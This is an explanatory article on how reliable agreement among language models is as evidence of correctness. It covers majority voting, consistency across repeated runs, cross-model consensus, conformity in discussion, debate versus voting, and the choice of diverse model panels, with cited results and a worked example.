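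The method works only for questions with a clear opposite, and it can't find shared errors that are consistent. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and reject that it is smaller, their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are right. The method finds fewer of a model's mistakes as the model becomes more consistent.

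## Does discussion or a more varied panel make agreement more reliable?

Since different models share so many errors, five of them may provide little more evidence than one. People try to address this by asking one model many times, treating the consensus as the correct answer, having models discuss the question, or picking models that seem as different as possible. Some of these methods improve accuracy, but others mostly increase agreement.

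### Asking one model many times

Majority voting over samples, also called self-consistency, asks a model the same question several times at a temperature above zero and returns the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports an early result in which voting over 40 samples raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The model doesn't have to be right more than half the time. Suppose it is right 30% of the time and gives each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. In 40 runs, we would expect 12 right answers and 4 of each wrong one, so the right answer will usually win. What matters is the margin:

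Δ = p(right answer) − p(most common wrong answer)

According to *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), the chance of a wrong result shrinks exponentially with the number of samples when the margin is positive, and the chance of a right result shrinks exponentially when it is negative. With only two possible answers, this is Condorcet's jury theorem applied to repeated runs of one model.

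*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured both effects on 198 difficult science questions. Compared with a single run, voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5 7B and 66% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because the gains on some questions can be larger than the losses on others. If a model has a 20% chance of giving the right answer and that answer loses the vote, its accuracy on the question falls by at most 20 points, but if the chance is 45% and the right answer wins, accuracy can rise by 55 points.

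More samples also make the right answer more likely to appear, but they don't necessarily help identify it. An answer with a probability of 10% will appear at least once in 50 runs 99.5% of the time, but it will almost never win a vote against a wrong answer with a probability of 60%. Bay and Yearick (2026) therefore argue in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the main difficulty is recognizing a right answer rather than producing one.

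Reasoning can make a model's errors harder to detect from disagreement among its samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to a question matched more often with reasoning on. Reasoning may still make a model right more often.

### When a model keeps giving the same answer

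Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked open models each question ten times and called an answer consistent if the model gave it at least nine times. They used a general knowledge test with four options per question and a medical test with five. The table shows results for three of the models.

| Model and test | Temperature | Questions answered consistently | Consistent answers that were right | Overall accuracy |
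|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, general | 0.3 | 79% | 73% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, general | 1.0 | 50% | 86% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general | 0.3 | 98% | 81% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general | 1.0 | 94% | 83% | 80.5% |
| BioMistral 7B, medical | 0.3 | 75% | 34% | 37.1% |
| BioMistral 7B, medical | 1.0 | 35% | 20% | 32.7% |

For the small Llama model, consistency is a useful sign that an answer is right, especially at the higher temperature. An answer with a probability of 0.99 almost always passes the consistency test, one with 0.9 passes 74% of the time, and one with 0.7 passes only 15% of the time. At a higher temperature, only the model's strongest preferences pass, and on general knowledge these were more often right.

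The larger Llama model answered nearly every question consistently, so its consistency is little help in judging whether any one answer is right. At the lower temperature, it gave a consistent wrong answer to 18% of all questions. At temperature 1, BioMistral's consistent answers were right 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five options.

At a temperature of 0.3, models with higher overall accuracy also tended to have more accurate consistent answers, with a correlation of 0.70 on the general test and 0.91 on the medical one. A model's record on similar questions may therefore be a better guide to whether its answer is right than its consistency. These models are fairly old, but *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) also found consistent wrong answers to financial questions in two families of frontier models, even when it required perfect consistency.

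### Using consensus as an answer key

Asking one model the same question repeatedly can't reveal the mistakes it makes every time, but asking a different model might. Mousavi Davoudi, Shafiee Fard and Amiri-Margavi (2025), in *Collective Reasoning Among LLMs*, tested this with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B. One model wrote roughly 100 difficult probability questions, each with four options and an answer. The other three answered them without seeing the first model's answers or each other's. The models then switched roles.

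| Author of the questions | All three agreed | At least two agreed | Majority matched the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 73.1% | 98.9% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4 | 64.7% | 91.2% | 87.3% |
| Gemini | 74.0% | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama | 40.9% | 90.3% | 66.7% |

Three models choosing at random would produce a majority 62.5% of the time, so the middle column is less impressive than it looks. But all three would agree only 6% of the time, and a majority would match the author's answer only 16% of the time. Random guessing can't explain the results, and the models came from four companies and had no contact. Disagreement could also help find badly written questions without an expert. If three models agree on most of Claude's questions but split on many of Llama's, that is a reason to check Llama's first.

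The study calls it "reliability" when the answering models match the model that wrote the question. A question therefore gets a perfect score if all four models take the same tempting but wrong shortcut in a probability puzzle, and counts as unreliable if the three answering models are right and the question's writer is wrong. High agreement could also mean that a question was easy, since asking for PhD-level difficulty in the prompt doesn't guarantee it. Without known answers, the study can't separate these cases.

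One of its statistical tests checks whether the models chose A, B, C and D equally often overall, which doesn't measure agreement. Models that agreed perfectly would fail it if the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters, and models that often disagreed could pass it if they all favored B. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues do recommend comparing the consensus with human experts in future work.

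Studies with answer keys show that consensus can work well. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 produce candidate answers and used models from other families to choose among them. This beat a vote among DeepSeek's own answers by 8.3 percentage points on olympiad problems and 2.6 on a difficult science test. On all seven tests, it also beat having DeepSeek check its own answers.

Consensus can also rank models by accuracy. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested how well four models, each in two modes, read the directions of symbols on eye charts. Agreement with the group's most common answer correlated with accuracy at 0.998. This worked because the group was usually right. The models also tended to say "right" when unsure, so on a chart where every symbol pointed right, they could agree and be correct without reading it.

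Sometimes the prompt causes the shared mistake. In *NepPlural* (2026), models labelled Nepali comments about migration by the kind of person who might have written them. When the prompt required a persona for every comment, the models agreed with one another but assigned personas even to comments that expressed none. A check based on agreement would have accepted these labels. When the models could abstain, their majority vote scored 0.85 against human labels, compared with 0.75 for a native speaker. Adding a fourth or fifth model with the original prompt would probably not have helped.

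Models can disagree with human labels without having done badly. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models diagnose students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring chats. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other and 0.52 to 0.60 with the final human labels. The two human raters scored about 0.59 with each other before they settled their differences. So the models matched the final labels nearly as well as the two people matched each other, but the models' agreement with each other made the labels look more certain than they were.

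### How far models move toward a group

Many systems let models see each other's answers and revise their own. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* measures how much a group's answer influences six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The experimenters used ten sentences with a missing word, such as "Despite its plain appearance, the soup at the small roadside café was surprisingly ____." Each model first filled each blank freely 100 times. It then answered multiple-choice questions that offered two words of interest and two fillers, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that a number of other participants had all chosen the same word. This was always the word of the pair that the model had chosen less often alone. The conformity shift is

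Δₙ = (share choosing that word after seeing *n* others) − (share choosing it alone)

If a model chose "tasty" in 10 of 100 runs when answering alone and in 59 of 100 after reading the group's answers, the shift would be 49 percentage points. The table shows the average shifts with ten other participants when the pair included the model's favorite word.

| The group's word | Shift |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often wrote itself | 49 points |
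| A word it never wrote, close in meaning to its favorite | 30 points |
| A word it never wrote, partly similar in meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never wrote, very different in meaning | 0 points |

For words the model often wrote itself, a single other participant produced a shift of 22 points. The shifts grew as participants were added, up to five, and then barely changed. With ten participants, they ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

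The experiment's design accounts for at most about 4 points of the shift. If a model is equally likely to pick either of two words, one will still come up less often by chance, in about 46 of 100 runs on average. The experiment would make that word the group's answer, and its count would rise to about 50 in a repeat even without social influence.

Several words can fit each sentence, so a model that switches hasn't necessarily made a mistake. But models moved most toward answers they already found plausible. If they do the same on factual questions, discussion could turn an error that several models find plausible into a unanimous answer.

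### Why the same agreement means less after discussion

In the earlier case, two models are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. The table shows what happens if the second model sees the first one's answer and sometimes switches to it when the two disagree.

| What the second model does | How often they agree | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own answer | 58% | 84% |
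| Switches half the time, whoever is right | 79% | 75% |
| Always switches | 100% | 70% |
| Switches half the time, but only when the first model is right | 68.5% | 87% |

In the second and third rows, agreement becomes more common but less reliable, because some models copy others. In the last row, it becomes both more common and more reliable. Achieving both requires a way to tell good reasons for switching answers from bad ones, such as an argument that exposes a calculation error or a program that runs the proposed code. Telling one model to be a contrarian doesn't provide this, because it will object whether or not the others are right.

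*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared discussion with a simple vote. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven tests, then revised their answers after reading those of other copies. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers, without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
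| Best of nine debate setups | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Five rounds in which every copy sees all the answers | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting did better on average than the best debate setup, even though that setup was chosen after the results were known. But for Qwen, the difference comes entirely from one arithmetic test. On the other six tests, voting and the best debate setup both average 73%.

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why discussion might not help. Each model's belief is like an urn with 6 balls for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one. To answer, the model draws a ball and puts it back. It then sees five answers from the group and adds a matching ball for each. On average, three of the new balls are right and two are wrong, so 9 of the 15 balls are now right, which is still 60%. A single debate may drift toward or away from the right answer, but the expected share of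 right balls stays the same, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

This proof treats each reply as a vote and ignores the argument that comes with it, so it can't show that arguments are useless. The experiments give its conclusion some support, because the average accuracy of the individual copies barely changed from round to round. But both models were small, and stronger ones may be better at recognizing a good argument.

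The researchers also tested a version of debate that used the answer key to make any copy that gave the right answer keep it for the remaining rounds. After five rounds in which every copy saw all the answers, Qwen's average rose to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for voting. This method requires knowing the answer in advance, but the result suggests how much a reliable way to check answers could improve a discussion.

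### Choosing models for difference

If discussion makes models less independent, one alternative is to start with models that are less alike. Knowing which company made each model is only a rough guide to how alike they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tries to measure how much models differ from their ordinary writing, using answers by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts from Infinity-Chat, the collection behind the Artificial Hivemind study.

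Their method uses file compression. If two texts have similar patterns, a compressor can store them together in little more space than one of them alone. With *C* for the compressed size, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together, the distance between them is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. If they compress to 520 bytes together, it is 0.24. Length and the mix of characters also affect this number, so the researchers shuffled the bytes of each answer, which keeps its length and characters but destroys their order, and measured the distances again. The final score is the part of the original distance that the shuffled distances don't predict.

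They then checked whether pairs with a higher score shared fewer mistakes on ten separate tests. For each pair, they took the cases where at least one model was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. The rate to expect by chance is

expected = h · p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates and *h* is how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models match. The corrected score has the same form as CAPA, (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). If both models are wrong 30% of the time and *h* is 0.5, the expected rate is 0.088. An observed rate of 0.20 then gives a corrected score of 0.12.

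Because it uses the other models' wrong answers, the baseline accounts for tempting wrong options. This is useful for comparing pairs, but two models with a corrected score of 0 may still share errors by choosing the same tempting options as the other models.

Pairs of models that differed more shared fewer errors on all ten tests, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity in meaning. This correlation is weak, and it shrank to −0.13 and −0.11 when the researchers measured meaning with two stronger embedding networks. In the main analysis, difference in meaning barely predicted shared errors when the researchers adjusted only for accuracy. So two models whose answers sound different may still make the same mistakes.

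Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible panels of five models and compared the 200 most varied with equally accurate panels. An answer counted if at least three of the five models gave it.

| Per 100 questions | Varied panels | Comparison panels |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

A majority answer was right about 86% of the time in the varied panels and 85% in the others, a small but real improvement. When the researchers required four matching answers, the varied panels answered fewer questions but were right about as often as the others when they did answer. When all five members were wrong, the varied panels also seemed less likely to agree on the same wrong answer, but that difference could have been due to chance.

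The method doesn't need an answer key, so it is useful for choosing a panel before the correct answers are available. But it can't create variety that the available models lack, and the result was weaker with some other compression programs.

### How to read a panel

Suppose an editor wants two models to check 400 factual questions, each with four options. The numbers in this example are invented.

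The editor first asks each model every question in a new conversation, with the options in random order and permission to say that none of them fits. The editor needs to save these answers before either model sees the other's, so that if the models discuss the questions later, it's clear which agreement was there from the start. Asking each question several times would also show which answers are unstable, but those runs still count as one model.

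The models agree on 312 of the 400 questions, or 78%. To estimate how often they would agree through general habits alone, the editor pairs the first model's answer to each question with the second model's answer to a different question chosen at random. If agreement drops to 27%, a shared tendency to pick certain letters can't explain the 78%. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) uses this kind of shuffle on questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after shuffling.

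Comparing against this null still doesn't separate shared knowledge from shared mistakes, so the editor also gives both models 100 similar questions with carefully checked answers. Unpublished questions are best, since the models may have seen published ones in training.

| Result on the known questions | Number |
|---|---|
| Both right | 66 |
| Only one right | 14 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 12 |
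| Both wrong, different answers | 8 |

The models agree on 78 of these questions and are right on 66 of them, or 85%. If each model is right 73% of the time and their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, agreed answers would be right about 96% of the time. So agreement is better evidence than one model's answer, but much weaker than it would be with independent models. With only 78 agreed answers, the true figure could plausibly be from 75% to 91%. The editor should also read the 12 shared errors. For example, if nine of them involve dates, agreement about dates is probably less reliable than the 85% average.

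If the new questions resemble the known ones, about 48 of the 312 agreed answers are wrong, and checking only the 88 disagreements would miss them all. The editor should also check a random sample of the agreed answers, and any that would have serious consequences if wrong, against something other than another model's opinion. This could be the original document for a date, or a program that repeats a calculation. The models can suggest sources and tests, but the editor still has to open the source or run the test.
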